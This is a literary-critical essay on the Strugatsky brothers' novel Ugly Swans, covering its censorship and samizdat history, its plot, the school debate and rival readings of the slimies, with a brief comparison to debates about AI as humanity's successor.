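# The Strugatskys' Ugly Swans as a Parable of Humanity's Successors

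## The novel, its publication and its story

*Ugly Swans* (*Gadkie lebedi*) is a science-fiction novel that the Soviet writers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky wrote in 1966 and 1967. It is set in an unnamed provincial town where the rain never stops. The town's teenagers have found new teachers in a colony of sick outcasts with yellow rings around their eyes. The townspeople call the outcasts slimies, but the teenagers prefer them to their parents. Eventually the children leave home to build a new world with these teachers, and the adults flee. Readers have disagreed ever since about how to interpret the ending. Instead of fleeing, the adults could have welcomed successors who may well be better than they are, fought them, or stayed to watch, as the hero does.

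The brothers came to fiction from other trades. Arkady (1925–1991) had studied English and Japanese and worked as a translator and editor, while Boris (1933–2012) was a computer mathematician at the Pulkovo observatory near Leningrad. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Strugatski, Arkady and Boris*, they began with an optimistic cycle about space exploration and humanity's progress towards utopia, but within a few years moved on to darker books in which history and bureaucracy hinder that progress. Abroad they are best known for *Roadside Picnic*, the source of Andrei Tarkovsky's film *Stalker*. They were hardly dissidents, and as late as 1994 Boris wrote that humanity had invented nothing more just or attractive than communism, a view relevant to a novel in which a new world sweeps away an old one.

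### From typescript to print

Any text meant for print in the Soviet Union had to pass the state censorship office, Glavlit. Suvin (2022) explains in *On the Strugatsky Brothers* that, as a result, a number of the Strugatskys' titles came out late, some never came out, and many were published with compromise changes. Censorship affected *Ugly Swans* more severely than most of their titles.

*The New World After the Flood* (Baselica, 2025), a study of the rain in the novel, reports that the brothers finished the book in 1967 for an anthology that Molodaya Gvardiya planned to bring out in 1968, and that Glavlit refused it. In other accounts, it was meant for a magazine. The two are easily confused because Molodaya Gvardiya was the name of both a magazine and a publishing house, and the publishing house had already issued several of the Strugatskys' books. SF Encyclopedia mistakenly lists publication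 in a Russian magazine in 1966–67, but those are the years in which the brothers wrote the novel, and no Soviet magazine printed it for another two decades.

The refusal came as the authorities were turning against philosophical science fiction. Between 1966 and 1968 the Party's propaganda department and the leadership of its youth league passed closed resolutions on what publishers could accept and ran press campaigns against particular writers. So the novel went into samizdat, the private copying and passing on of texts that the censors would not let into print. One copy survives in the archive of the Iofe Center, as 161 unbound, undated typewritten pages. The archivists describe it as "not 1st copy", which presumably means it is a carbon. The same archive has a samizdat copy of the Strugatskys' *Tale of the Troika*, with a handwritten note on its wrapper naming the married couple who made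 it.

In 1972 the émigré press Posev published *Ugly Swans* in West Germany without asking the Strugatskys. Baselica places this edition in Munich, but SF Encyclopedia correctly places it in Frankfurt am Main, where Posev had its offices. Baselica notes that Posev was founded by Russian émigrés from the Union of Russian Solidarists, an anti-Soviet organisation. Soviet authors whose work it published were therefore under pressure to explain themselves, and the brothers published a disavowal in the newspaper *Literaturnaya Gazeta* that same year. The disavowal did little to help them, and each further foreign edition made it harder for them to publish officially. They also disavowed the first English translation, by Alice Stone Nakhimovsky and Alexander Nakhimovsky, which Macmillan published in New York in 1979.

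Soviet readers could finally buy the novel in 1987, when the Soviet Latvian magazine *Daugava* serialised it in its first seven issues of the year as *The Time of Rains* (*Vremya dozhdya*). A second magazine, *Priroda i chelovek*, ran a version under the same title in 1988.

By then the brothers had found another use for the book. In 1982 they had written *Lame Fate*, a novel about a Moscow writer with a secret manuscript, and for the manuscript they had borrowed chapters from a different unpublishable work of their own, *The Doomed City*. In October 1984 Boris suggested using *Ugly Swans* instead, complete, and in January 1985 they joined the two texts. His afterword, which SF in Translation's *Lame Fate/Ugly Swans by Arkady and Boris Strugatsky* quotes, gives the reason: *Ugly Swans* was also about a writer in a totalitarian state, and it dealt with the questions that tormented the hero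 of *Lame Fate*. The Leningrad magazine *Neva* accepted only the Moscow chapters and printed them in 1986. Boris blamed censorship for the omission. Samuil Lurie, who ran the magazine's prose department, remembered the matter differently: the editors had thought *Ugly Swans* a finished work that deserved to appear separately. The combined novel came out in 1989, and in 2020 in Maya Vinokour's English translation. (Baselica's abstract dates the writing of *Lame Fate* as a whole to 1965–66, but its Moscow chapters take place in January 1982.)

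In the outer story, Felix Sorokin, fifty-six, writes war scripts for money and belongs to the Union of Writers, which keeps nagging him to take some pages to a linguistic institute for an experiment. At home he keeps a blue folder with the one thing he has written that matters to him, the unfinished story of Victor Banev and the town in the rain. The chapters of the two stories alternate. The institute has a machine that rates manuscripts, and one of Sorokin's colleagues suspects that the authorities are using writers' pages to train a mechanical censor to detect subtext. In fact, the machine calculates how many readers a text will probably have, regardless of its artistic merit. Sorokin cannot bring himself to submit the folder. According to SF in Translation, he brings an old review instead, and it scores low; according to Baselica, he brings some translations. The machine's operator is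 a grey-eyed man called Mikhail Afanasyevich, the first name and patronymic of Mikhail Bulgakov, whose novel *The Master and Margarita* stayed unpublished until long after his death. The operator cares only that Sorokin should finish the story in the blue folder, and he reads aloud to him its ending, which Sorokin has not yet written.

### The town in the rain

Victor Banev is a fashionable, middle-aged writer from the capital who is usually drunk. He has annoyed the country's president, who told him to "stop strumming", and has returned to his childhood town in what amounts to exile. The word "strumming" fits Boris Strugatsky's description of Banev as a composite of the Soviet bards, poets who sang their own verses to the guitar. One of them, Vladimir Vysotsky, let the brothers use a slightly altered version of one of his songs in the book. In his preface to *Destinos truncados*, the Spanish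 edition of the combined novel, Justo E. Vasco describes Banev as a younger and angrier alter ego of Sorokin.

The book opens just after a family quarrel. In the Bulgarian translation, the Strugatskys' *Времето на дъжда*, Banev's daughter Irma, a thin, long-legged girl with a polite and oddly adult smile, closes the door carefully behind her and leaves her father shaken, though she has not been rude. He first thinks she was cruel, then that she simply did not care, as if she had proved a theorem to her parents, reported the result and calmly left. Her mother Lola, Banev's former wife, wants him to find a boarding school or another way to get the girl out of town.

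Lola's reason is the slimies. The Russian word is *mokretsy*, from the word for "wet", and Vinokour translates it as "clammies". They live in a leper colony, which the authorities set up outside the town some twenty years earlier. An outsider needs a special permit to go in, though the slimies themselves may come out, and they do, in dark glasses and scarves. They suffer from what people call yellow leprosy. They seem to have no emotions and a great deal of intelligence, and they need books as badly as they need water; Vasco writes that they die when someone cuts them off from knowledge. The adults of the town blame them for everything that has gone wrong, starting with the weather. Apple trees are dying of damp in the front gardens, mould covers the houses, many of them boarded up, and the domestic animals have disappeared. Above all the adults blame the slimies for the children, who adore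 them. (SF Encyclopedia's entry has a mysterious fog enveloping Moscow. The rain falls on a town without a name, in a country without a name, and Moscow belongs only to Sorokin's half of the combined book, where there is a snowstorm.)

The state is divided over the colony. The army guards the slimies and seems to protect them. The burgomaster opposes them and is the patron of the local fascist youths, who belong to the Legion of Freedom and carry rubber truncheons. Illuminated signs in the streets call the president the father of the people.

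Banev spends his evenings drinking and talking in the hotel restaurant. His companions are Ram Quadriga, a painter even drunker than Banev; Yul Golem, the chief physician of the leper colony, who knows more about his patients than he says outright; and Pavor Summan, a sanitary inspector with a low opinion of mankind. The brothers chose the names carefully. In Jewish legend, a golem is a man of clay who carries out his maker's orders, and Golem is the slimies' go-between with the outside world. *Pavor* is Latin for terror. Banev also has a lover, Diana, a nurse at the sanatorium who sides with the slimies and gets medicines to them. Her former husband, the famous philosopher Zurzmansor, has become one of them.

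Through Irma, Banev meets her friend Bol-Kunats, a polite and alarmingly clever boy who invites him, as a visiting celebrity, to meet the pupils of the town school. Banev expects to talk about his books, but the teenagers reason better than he does and see no value in the world he comes from. He leaves badly shaken.

The conspiracy plot, until now in the background of all the drinking, then comes into the open. Someone has abducted a slimy. Banev works out that Pavor, supposedly a sanitary inspector, is an agent of one of the security services, in town to collect information about the slimies, and that he was behind the abduction. Largely out of spite, Banev reports him to the military. He receives an award in the president's name and leave to return to the capital, so the disobedient writer has earned his pardon by informing on someone. This uncomfortable success is brief, because soon very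 little remains of the state that pardoned him.

The children suddenly move to the leper colony and announce that they will not be coming back. Their parents run after them through the downpour. At the colony, a voice calms the crowd with a stern and solemn speech, but the parents do not get their children back. Soon afterwards, overwhelming terror drives the adults out of the town, while the slimies come in and occupy its buildings. For a few hours this looks like an ordinary seizure of power.

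At the end of the novel, Golem, the last to go, tells Banev that there are no slimies any more, that there will not be any, and that there never were. He suggests that they leave together, but Banev refuses because looking is his profession, and Diana stays with him because she has nobody else now. The rain stops, the sun comes out for the first time in the book, and the town begins to evaporate. Concrete fortifications crumble, weapons rust away, and drink turns into spring water. The old order's defenders lose the use of their equipment, but nobody in the town has killed them. Banev and Diana walk into the brightness and meet Irma and Bol-Kunats, who have grown up in a single day and are plainly happy. Diana laughs, and Banev sees a woman he had not suspected was there. He thinks that all this is very fine, then tells himself in the novel's last line, in Vinokour's translation, "I'd better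 not forget to go back," without asking where he would go back to now that the town is dissolving around him.

### The title

In Hans Christian Andersen's story "The Ugly Duckling", farmyard birds torment a hatchling for its looks until it grows up and turns out to be a swan. The Strugatskys' title keeps the adjective from the tale's Russian title, *Gadkii utyonok*, but replaces the duckling with swans. Andersen's bird grows up to be beautiful, which proves the ducks wrong. The Strugatskys' birds are already swans, far beyond the ducks who hatched them, but they are still ugly. The Russian adjective is harsher than the English one because *gadkii* also means nasty or vile, and describes conduct as much as looks. Most of the town would use it for Irma's behaviour to her parents in the first scene.

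The novel also changes the point of view. Andersen's reader follows the cygnet and waits for the other animals to be proved wrong, but the Strugatskys' reader follows Banev, who is one of the ducks. He can see that his daughter has become something remarkable, and he does not much like being near it. Golem completes the reversal shortly before the end, when he calls Banev a poor beautiful duckling. The brothers had originally meant to end the novel there.

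## The argument between the children and the adults

Banev gets his first long look at the children in the fifth chapter, when he comes to their school to talk to them. He was once a pupil there, and while he waits he wanders through the classrooms, hoping in vain for a fond memory. He finds the emblem of the Legion of Freedom carved deep into the windowsill by his old seat, and remembers with shame how sure he was of being one of the chosen. He therefore has some experience of clever, confident children with plans for the world. He later tells Golem that at sixteen he was a senior knight in the Legion and understood absolutely everything.

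### The meeting at the school

About fifty boys and girls between ten and fourteen are waiting in the hall, and all of them have read Victor Banev's books. Someone hands up a note asking him not to talk about the achievements of science and to speak to them as equals. He offers the usual entertainment, such as how he wrote a novel or anecdotes about famous writers, and they politely decline. Then a pimply boy asks what he would like them to become.

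Banev says, more or less at random, that he would like the children to be clever, honest and kind, to love their work, and to work only for the good of people. They spend much of the next hour criticizing this answer.

They begin with the word "clever". Banev defines a clever person as one who knows how limited his knowledge is, tries to extend it and succeeds. A girl objects that the definition is not functional, because any fool could decide that it fits him, especially if the people around him agreed. She has a point, since Banev has not said who judges whether the person succeeds. He falls back on an old joke that a fool is someone who thinks differently. Audiences usually laugh at it, but here nobody does, and the girl concludes that if he wants them to be clever, he wants them to think and feel as he does.

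Then she asks which people are meant by "the good of people". She says she has found nothing but negation in his books, and that the characters are dirty and repulsive. Banev replies that he would like the children to make such people clean and pleasant. He says a writer is an instrument that registers the state of society and hardly changes it. Reforms or machine guns change society, he says, and nowadays science does. Someone in the hall calls this trivial and objects that the people he describes do not want anyone to change them, and are so worn out that nobody would wish to try. The speaker adds that they do not deserve it and should be left to rot.

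Banev answers that an unshaven, bad-tempered, permanently drunk man may have been through hell and stayed human, and that it can be an honour to shake his hand. The children are unmoved, but his reply is better than he thinks. They first claimed that these people do not want to change and then that they do not deserve help, without giving an argument that connects the two claims. The children also know most of these people only from novels.

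### A world in which nobody needs anybody

A boy with a shaven head asks what progress is. Banev defines it as the movement of society towards a state in which people do not kill, oppress or torture one another. The next question is what people do instead, and somebody mutters that they eat and drink as much as they need. Banev sees nothing wrong with that, since there have been few periods in history when people could. He considers an end to killing and oppression a necessary condition of progress, and expects the sufficient conditions to come with time.

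Bol-Kunats now describes a world that meets the definition. If automation continues at its present pace, machines will push most of the working population out of production and services within a few decades. Life will otherwise be very good. Everyone will have enough to eat, nobody will oppress anybody or get in anybody's way, and nobody will need anybody. In the Bulgarian translation, a few hundred thousand people keep the old machines running and design new ones, while the remaining billions are of no use to anyone. Bol-Kunats asks whether that would be good.

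Banev finds the idea somehow insulting. Still, he says it would be better than what we have now, so it is progress of a kind and, on reflection, worth trying. Bol-Kunats asks whether he can imagine a person who would flatly refuse to live there. Banev thinks of people who love power and would be bored with no one to command, but decides that even they would come, for the rare chance of turning paradise into a pigsty. His own heroes would find the rest they have earned. The pimply boy stands up, shaking his head sadly. He says such a future is perfectly acceptable for Banev and his heroes, but for the children it is a graveyard, the end of hope and of humanity.

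Bol-Kunats uses the thought experiment as a counterexample, granting Banev everything he asked for and showing that something is still missing. Strictly speaking, this does not refute Banev, because he claimed only to be giving necessary conditions. But when he says he would try this world, he reveals that he would be content with it, and the children cannot forgive him for that.

It is less clear that Banev is wrong. He has charged armoured vehicles on horseback with a sabre and nearly died of dysentery in an encirclement, so a few billion idle, well-fed people may not look much like a graveyard to him. Bol-Kunats also assumes that people are no longer needed once their work isn't. Automation could make a man's labour superfluous while his daughter and his drinking companions still needed him. Banev's own daughter, Irma, has admittedly stopped needing him, but automation didn't cause that.

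The pimply boy then condemns the whole older generation. He says they rotted in trenches and blew themselves up under tanks, and nobody was better off for it. They cursed their government as if they deserved a better one. He adds courteously that he did not mean Mr Banev personally. Banev is rattled because he agrees with much of this and finds himself defending things he hates. The children have reached these conclusions by thinking, whereas adults reach them, if at all, after ruining their own lives and several other people's.

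### "Only build"

In his best reply of the afternoon, he tells the children that they are cruel, even if they mean well, and that cruelty produces only more grief. He argues that destroying the old world to build a new one on its ruins is an old idea that has never led to the result people wanted. The things that make people want to destroy the old world adapt most easily to destruction. They become indispensable to it, survive it, rule the new world and finally kill the brave destroyers.

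The phrase about the old world and the new echoes the Russian words of "The Internationale", which was the Soviet anthem until 1944, so samizdat readers would hardly have needed an example. The warning applies even to revolutionaries with good motives, because destruction requires ruthless people, and the old world has plenty of them.

While Banev is speaking, a slimy comes in. The children all rise, and Banev sees that Irma is happy. Bol-Kunats then answers that the children do not intend to destroy the old world, only to build a new one. He says Banev is the cruel one, because Banev cannot imagine building without destroying. He adds that the children will even help Banev's generation reach its own paradise, with as much food and drink as it likes.

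This is a clever answer because it leaves Banev's account of revolutions unchallenged but denies that it applies. If nobody destroys anything, the ruthless have nothing to do. But the offer at the end is strange, because a few minutes earlier the children called the same paradise of food and drink a graveyard. They are offering their parents a future they consider unfit for human beings. Banev notices this, and back at the hotel he tells Pavor that the children's idea of progress is to drive everyone else into reservations, where they will not get underfoot.

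Banev has already raised another objection in the hall, that people had to destroy old worlds because those worlds hated the new and smothered it. Bol-Kunats replies that the present old world will not hinder the children and will even help them. He adds that history no longer runs as it used to, so there is no point in appealing to it. He gives no reason for either claim, and Banev is too tired to ask for one.

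The old world helps by protecting the colony, which a General Pferd guards with barbed wire and machine guns. Zurzmansor later explains that certain gentlemen imagine the slimies are working for them, and the slimies do not correct them. The building of the new world therefore depends on other people's weapons and on a misunderstanding. The children's promise begins to look doubtful well before the end of the book, whether or not they keep it.

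### The parents at the gate

Driving with Golem after the school meeting, Banev admits that he has nothing to attract these children with. He then sees Irma standing barefoot in the rain with Bol-Kunats and a slimy. Furious, he jumps out and orders her into the car. She obeys after what looks to him like a silent consultation with the slimy. He takes one of her feet to warm it, as a father should, and finds that his hands are colder than her feet.

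Banev's claim on Irma is weak, because she was twelve before she saw him. Lola, who brought her up, has a stronger claim. Lola shouts, blames everyone else, and complains that any slimy matters a hundred times more to the girl than her mother does. But when Irma leaves a note saying she will never return, Lola is close to tears as she telephones Banev.

That morning thousands of people go to the colony on foot, on bicycles and in whatever vehicles will start. Some of the parents at the fence went hungry and barefoot so that their children had shoes, and one woman has never hit hers. A man shouts that the children came from his seed and he will do what he likes with them. Somebody says that they must all be fit for the scrapheap if their own children have run away to the sick, and that nobody forced the children to go. Someone else keeps calling for Monka. Legionaries in golden shirts line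 up in front of the soldiers, and Banev, who can see the machine gun on the tower, expects a massacre.

Then a voice comes from all sides, bored and immensely patient, like a giant talking over his shoulder. It tells the parents that the children left of their own accord because their parents finally disgusted them. The children do not want to grow up as drunkards, slaves and petty conformists, it says, and they have no use for their parents' families or state. It accuses the parents of crippling the children in their own image. From tomorrow, the parents may visit every day after three o'clock. Buses will leave the square at half past two, and the voice says the burgomaster should provide more. Whether the children go on wanting to see their parents will depend on what the parents can give them. When the crowd does not move, a heavy, wet gust of wind strikes everyone in the face, and people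 start for home.

The parents have good grounds for complaint. The woman who never hit her child receives the same sentence as the man who thinks he owns his, and neither gets a hearing. The speaker insists that the children chose freely, but also says that in the first days "we" can still make them attend the visits. Teachers who can do that have a lot of power over ten-year-olds, and a parent outside the wire cannot know how else they use it. Banev had the same suspicion after the school meeting, when he wondered whether the slimies were controlling the children and there was no new generation at all.

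The next morning the hotel porter tells him that some of the parents stayed behind, cut the wire and went in, and that the machine guns opened fire. The porter did not see it, but Teddy, the hotel's barman, is at home with a bullet wound. Teddy's grandson is among the children. The soldiers did the shooting, on their side of the fence, and the children have not hurt anyone.

Back in his room after the speech, Banev argues with himself. He thinks it is enough for a wolf to teach her cubs to bite as she does, or for a hare to teach hers to run, but a human being who tells a child "think like me" commits a crime. Yet he wonders who in the colony will replace a mother's hands, or a father who pretends to be a tiger. The slimies might have something just as good, since he has seen how Irma looked at one of them. And neither she nor Bol-Kunats will ever put on a golden shirt, which he thinks is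 as much as he asks of people. This matters a great deal in a town whose burgomaster boasts that his Legion is its pride.

Lola had originally asked him to find the girl a boarding school, and in a sense the girl now has one. According to *Strugatsky's high theory of upbringing*, the brothers had insisted on such schools since their early utopian books, as "incubators" of a bright future. In *Ugly Swans* they show what it might be like to be a parent when such a school opens.

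### The burgomaster and the spy

The burgomaster makes a better case than his character would suggest. Over sturgeon in the hotel restaurant, he tells Banev that the town was a spa with healing water and a splendid climate. Then the rain came and the guests caught colds, and a well-known physicist who had come for a rest developed the yellow disease and ended up in the colony. Now the hotel is empty and people are moving away. The burgomaster complained to higher and higher offices until the highest sent his complaint back down. He also went to the colony to plead with the slimies, who blinked at him as if he were a sparrow.

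The burgomaster is also a fascist who sets mantraps for the sick slimies. He has heard that they cannot live without reading, but he holds up their deliveries of books, so Banev steals an impounded lorry and delivers the books himself. Yet the burgomaster is right to blame the slimies for the weather. Zurzmansor later says openly that the authorities allow them to experiment with the climate. Their experiments have ruined the town's livelihood without the townspeople's consent, and a decent burgomaster would have had the same grievance.

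Pavor, the security agent, is harder to assign to either side. One evening he announces that nine-tenths of mankind, or perhaps nineteen-twentieths, should be exterminated. He says the masses have done their work by producing civilisation and are now as dead as an old potato that has sprouted. In his view Hitler, whose name he pretends to forget, merely chose the wrong criterion. Banev replies that Pavor would go into the oven with the rest. Pavor's theory is uncomfortably close to the view of the speaker in the school hall who wanted Banev's characters left to rot, though the children at least propose to feed people.

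A few days later Pavor takes it all back and, white-faced and apparently sincere, warns Banev about the slimies. He says the president may throw Banev in prison, but will pardon him before some public holiday and ask him to dinner. Zurzmansor, he says, will look at Banev through a magnifying glass, classify him as dung, wipe him into the bin and forget that he existed. The slimies will hold the world so firmly that ordinary people will have no place in it. This is the most serious argument against the successors, and it comes from a kidnapper whose captive starved to death for lack of books. Before Pavor can explain what will happen in ten years' time, two men in grey coats come in and arrest him because Banev has denounced him.

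The Strugatskys clearly want readers to distrust this side. Banev remarks that the town blames the slimies because it has no Jews, and he jokes about the blood of Christian infants. *The Representations and Reassessment of the Holocaust in the Novels*, which discusses this book and two others by the Strugatskys, concludes that in all three the only ethical choice is to resist the social and technological machinery of coercion, even when resistance looks hopeless. That conclusion plainly condemns Pavor and the Legion. But Banev also draws on the same memories to imagine the slimies as persecutors. When he hears that the children have gone, he pictures them weeping in a grey column between guards with black bandages for faces, and a moment later laughing and splashing through the puddles. He cannot tell which picture is true, and the machine guns at the colony's gate are also machinery of coercion.

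### What Golem and Zurzmansor tell Banev

Golem prefers not to explain. When Banev asks whether the slimies are turning the children against their parents, Golem replies that people already set white against black and the stupid against the clever, so this should be no surprise. He is more forthcoming over cognac. He says that some people live in the past, like the president, and some live in the present, like Banev. A small number live in the future, on little islands of it that have formed in the present. They expect nothing good from the past, and today is only raw material to them. He tenderly calls them devilishly clever, with strange desires and none of the ordinary ones. He also suggests that Banev may be the one behind the barbed wire.

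Treating the present as raw material fits badly with the promise to build without destroying anything. If the slimies build with the present, their materials include a town's climate and its children.

Zurzmansor is more direct. He has lunch with Banev on the day of the speech at the gate and brings greetings from Irma. He offers Banev a literary prize, money in hard times and, if necessary, a private edition for the slimies. Banev concludes that someone is buying him again. Zurzmansor denies it and says that a moral value can be destroyed but not bought. According to Zurzmansor, the president thinks he bought the painter Quadriga but got only the craftsman, and the painter in Quadriga died. Zurzmansor tells Banev that the slimies want him exactly as he is and would have no use for him as a supporter.

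This seems to refute Pavor only for adults like Banev, whom the successors need. Zurzmansor says in passing that the most common type of person has almost nothing beyond a set of reflexes, and that this is why creative people are so valuable. Banev may be safe, but Pavor's description of the magnifying glass still looks about right for Teddy and Lola, who have no novels to offer.

### Artificial successors

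People now argue in similar terms about artificial intelligence. Chakrabarti's *After Interregnum, Indra's Net* asks whether a superintelligence could be a "Good Successor" to humanity. The essay names the AI researcher Richard Sutton, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach and the scientist James Lovelock among those who suggest that people might yield gracefully. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Paul Christiano, who have all written on the dangers of AI, worry about a future that human values no longer shape. Zurzmansor would like Chakrabarti's own proposal that a universe of purely industrial computation would be worthless, but that art might give it value. Pavor would recognise the idea that people may have to show a planetary mind why it should keep them as more than dead biomass.

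The comparison with artificial successors breaks down because the successors in the colony are the town's own sons and daughters. The parents have lost them, but they can still hope that the children are happy, and be glad of it. They do not have to wonder whether the children can feel happiness at all, as people might with an artificial successor. Its makers might be proud of it, but it would not be anyone's child, as Monka is. People could, however, hand the world over to it and still have their children at home.

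## What the slimies are and whether their new world is good

The parents at the fence do not know who has taken in their children, and the reader never fully finds out. Golem has a medical explanation, and Boris Strugatsky later gave his readers a very different one. Critics mostly ignore both and ask whom the slimies stand for.

### Patients or visitors

According to Golem, the slimies have a genetic disease that is the beginning of a new kind of human being, cleverer and morally better than the present kind. As their doctor, he knows more about them than anyone else in town, but he is also their go-between and hardly impartial. The slimies' yellow rings, boils and ulcers fit his diagnosis. At least two of them led ordinary lives before they fell ill, but a genetic disease can appear late in life. Zurzmansor had a wife and a career in philosophy, and the physicist in the burgomaster's complaint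 had come to the spa for a rest.

The children are harder to explain. Somebody at the fence laments that they have run away to the sick, so presumably nobody thinks the children are sick themselves. Irma, then, has changed because of something she learned. If that is right, the new species does not inherit the town, and it vanishes on the day of its victory.

If the slimies are a later type of human being, as Golem says, they wrong nobody merely by existing, since a species needs no permission to evolve. But that doesn't necessarily make them better. We have only Golem's word that they are morally superior, and the Legion of Freedom also believes that it is a superior type.

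Boris Strugatsky answered readers' questions online from 1998 to 2012, and in one answer he confirmed that the slimies came from a terrible future and had returned to the past to change it. They succeeded, and so erased both that future and themselves. This explains Golem's strangest remark, that Banev may assume the slimies never existed. It also fits Golem's earlier talk of people who live on islands of the future.

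Other details fit less well with the idea that the slimies came from the future. The physicist caught the yellow disease on holiday, so he doesn't seem to have come from the future. The burgomaster recalls that slimies lived all over the country before the colony opened. And if the slimies never existed, someone else must have taught Irma, who appears as an adult. Time-travel stories usually have this kind of inconsistency, and readers tend to forgive it.

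The explanation that the slimies have travelled back from a terrible future answers Pavor's warning about a world in their grip, because they leave the world to the children and cease to exist. They would also know, as the parents do not, how the world turns out if the children grow up at home. That might have been an excellent reason for taking the children if the slimies had told anyone. However, that future presumably contains other people too, some with children of their own. The slimies also erase these people, and nobody in the novel asks whether they consented.

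### Intellectuals or a persecuted people

Baselica calls the slimies a transparent metaphor for the intelligentsia, the educated class that in Russia has often thought of itself as the nation's conscience. They live on books, care little for comfort and teach the young, while the burgomaster delays their books as a censor might. The barbed wire around their colony also fits the metaphor. General Pferd protects the colony because the slimies have promised the army a superweapon, and the Soviet state had a similar arrangement with the nuclear physicists it kept in closed towns.

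The difficulty with reading the slimies as a metaphor for the intelligentsia is that Banev and the painter Quadriga belong to it too, and neither is a slimy. The metaphor also flatters the people most likely to propose it, since samizdat readers could easily recognise themselves in despised outcasts who starve without books. If it is correct, though, nobody is replacing mankind, and the question becomes whether educated people may bring up other people's children against the parents' wishes. Every country with compulsory schooling has answered yes, at least for part of the day.

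In *The Representations and Reassessment of the Holocaust in the Novels*, Denis Sobolev agrees that the slimies are intellectuals, but argues that the Strugatskys consistently liken them to Jews. Banev's joke about the town having no Jews is one of many such remarks. Diana says that people hate Jews in some places, black people in others, and slimies here. Banev is struck by Zurzmansor's magnificent Semitic nose. The burgomaster says in a speech that backward people used to persecute the slimies and that foreign occupiers began exterminating them. The invaders' tanks were "Rheinmetalls", after the German arms firm. On the morning the children leave, somebody says that these are not the occupiers and that nobody has taken the children to be shot or to the ovens. No character in the book is identifiably Jewish, so it is hard to attribute this many comparisons to chance.

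Suvin knew of the Jewish interpretation and found it too narrow. He replied that if the slimies are Jews, then so are all poets, as the poet Marina Tsvetaeva had said. He preferred to see them as utopian intellectuals of any kind, "any midwives of the New".

A more serious problem is that antisemites' accusations are false, while two of the town's main accusations are true. The slimies do tamper with the weather and take the children. Sobolev bases his interpretation on this. The colony looks like a ghetto, but the wire protects the people inside. A young soldier at the gate tells Banev that he would gladly let him in, but "they" admit nobody without a pass. In Sobolev's view, the novel's victims become both its liberators and its executioners.

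Sobolev disagrees with Marat Grinberg, another scholar of the novel's Holocaust echoes. Grinberg suggests that Banev may be reliving the Holocaust when he imagines the children in a grey column under guard, and says that the scene is the opposite of what really happens, because the children leave happily. Sobolev objects that the world of the novel had no Holocaust for Banev to remember, and that the Strugatskys never choose between the grey column and the happy one. Grinberg seems right about the happiness, since Irma is plainly happy when her father next sees her. Sobolev's own evidence also weakens his objection about memory. Occupiers exterminated slimies in Banev's country, and people there still make remarks about ovens, so Banev might be remembering that extermination.

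This interpretation is the most awkward for the parents, because they have a real grievance, but anyone in this town who voices it sounds like the burgomaster.

### The High Theory of Upbringing

Whoever the slimies are, their work is teaching, and the Strugatskys had held views on teaching since before they were novelists. In 1948 Arkady, aged about twenty-three, wrote in a letter that family upbringing was unacceptably random. He wanted children to leave their parents at around five for closed boarding schools in the best climates, where mentors would discover what each child was good at. The brothers put a school of this kind into their early utopia *Noon: 22nd Century*. Boris did not name the idea until 1996, when he called it the High Theory of Upbringing. He meant a planetary system in which the best professionals would raise children outside the family. The teacher would look for each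 child's main talent and keep the parents from passing on their own bad experience of life.

According to their biographer, Ant Skalandis, the brothers named this theory but never developed it. Boris later told readers that children in the world of the books left home at the age of one, well before the age of five. He did not explain how a whole planet would find enough gifted teachers.

The argument from randomness is stronger than it may look, because children do not choose their parents, and it is hard to see why a legionary's son should have to grow up among legionaries. The voice at the colony gate made much the same argument. But a child gets a loving mother by chance just as another gets a brutal one, so the argument counts equally against all parents. The literary scholar E. A. Velikanova described the result as the forced necessity of orphanhood. The brothers had some experience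 of this. In 1942 sixteen-year-old Arkady lost his father while the two were being evacuated from besieged Leningrad, and eight-year-old Boris spent part of the siege in an orphanage where the staff stole the food.

Better teachers can also abuse their position. In a story from *Noon*, a much-loved teacher learns that his boys are planning to run away, and he sets them against one another to gain time. The writer Dmitry Bykov has said that every innovative teacher builds a class like a sect, on the belief that the rest of the world is sinful. The school hall in *Ugly Swans*, where all the children rise when a slimy walks in, rather resembles such a sect. Still, the children do not all think alike. One would leave Banev's drunkards to rot, while Bol-Kunats would feed them.

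The brothers also changed the school's purpose between *Noon* and *Ugly Swans*. In *Noon*, a good society already exists and runs its own boarding schools. Sobolev points out that *Ugly Swans* is one of the few Strugatsky novels without a communist Earth even in the background. People call Golem a communist, but his party is illegal and has no visible influence. Nothing in the novel's country is leading towards a better society, so the slimies need a complete break with history, which Sobolev calls secular messianism. Their pupils have to create the good society that ought to have educated them. The parents therefore have nothing to contribute, and letting a child go home for the holidays is a risk.

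### The promise to destroy nothing

At the school, Bol-Kunats assures Banev that the children will only build. But in the last chapter somebody clearly destroys the town, which crackles and hisses, turns porous and transparent, and collapses into heaps of dirt that then disappear.

Sobolev considers both this promise and the promise of daily visits false, because the parents become refugees and lose their children for good. He leaves open whether the children misunderstood their teachers or the teachers misled them. Baselica is more lenient. She sees the rain as a cleansing force and the sun as completing the cleansing, and she argues that people brought the catastrophe on themselves through moral decay. For that last point she relies on Pavor, who wanted to exterminate most of mankind. She also treats the flood as an act of nature, although the slimies influenced the weather.

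The children have a narrow defence. Nobody dies when the buildings dissolve, because they are empty, and few readers will miss the weapons. But the buildings are empty because terror drove their owners out, and whoever caused that terror can't use the empty buildings as an excuse. If the slimies caused it, as they probably did, then they destroyed the town by first driving people out and then dissolving what was left. The children may have had no part in this, and in that sense they may have kept their word. Even so, they had offered Banev's generation as much food and drink as it liked, and now the drink has turned into spring water.

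Early in the book, Golem warns that the rain will wash the empty city away and that a new crop will come up with no weeds in it. In Vinokour's English translation, there will be "nary a person" to enjoy this new universe, and Baselica concludes that the new earth will have no people. In the original Russian, Golem says only that *we* will not be there, which does not rule out the children.

### The chapter the brothers added

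According to Boris Strugatsky, the brothers thought of the happy ending late, while they were trying to prepare the novel for publication. The earlier version ended with Golem's remark about the duckling, without the sunlight, the happy, grown-up Irma or the thought of going back. In that ending, Golem pitied Banev and knew more than he did, and the reader could not tell whether the children had been right to go.

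The sunlit chapter is hard to dismiss as a concession to the censors. The brothers kept it in 1989, when they published the novel inside *Lame Fate* and had much less to fear from censorship. Its scenes of an army in flight and a town evaporating were also unlikely to reassure an official in 1967. Boris's time-travel explanation depends heavily on this chapter, where Golem says the slimies never were. In the version that stopped at the duckling, they may not have come from the future.

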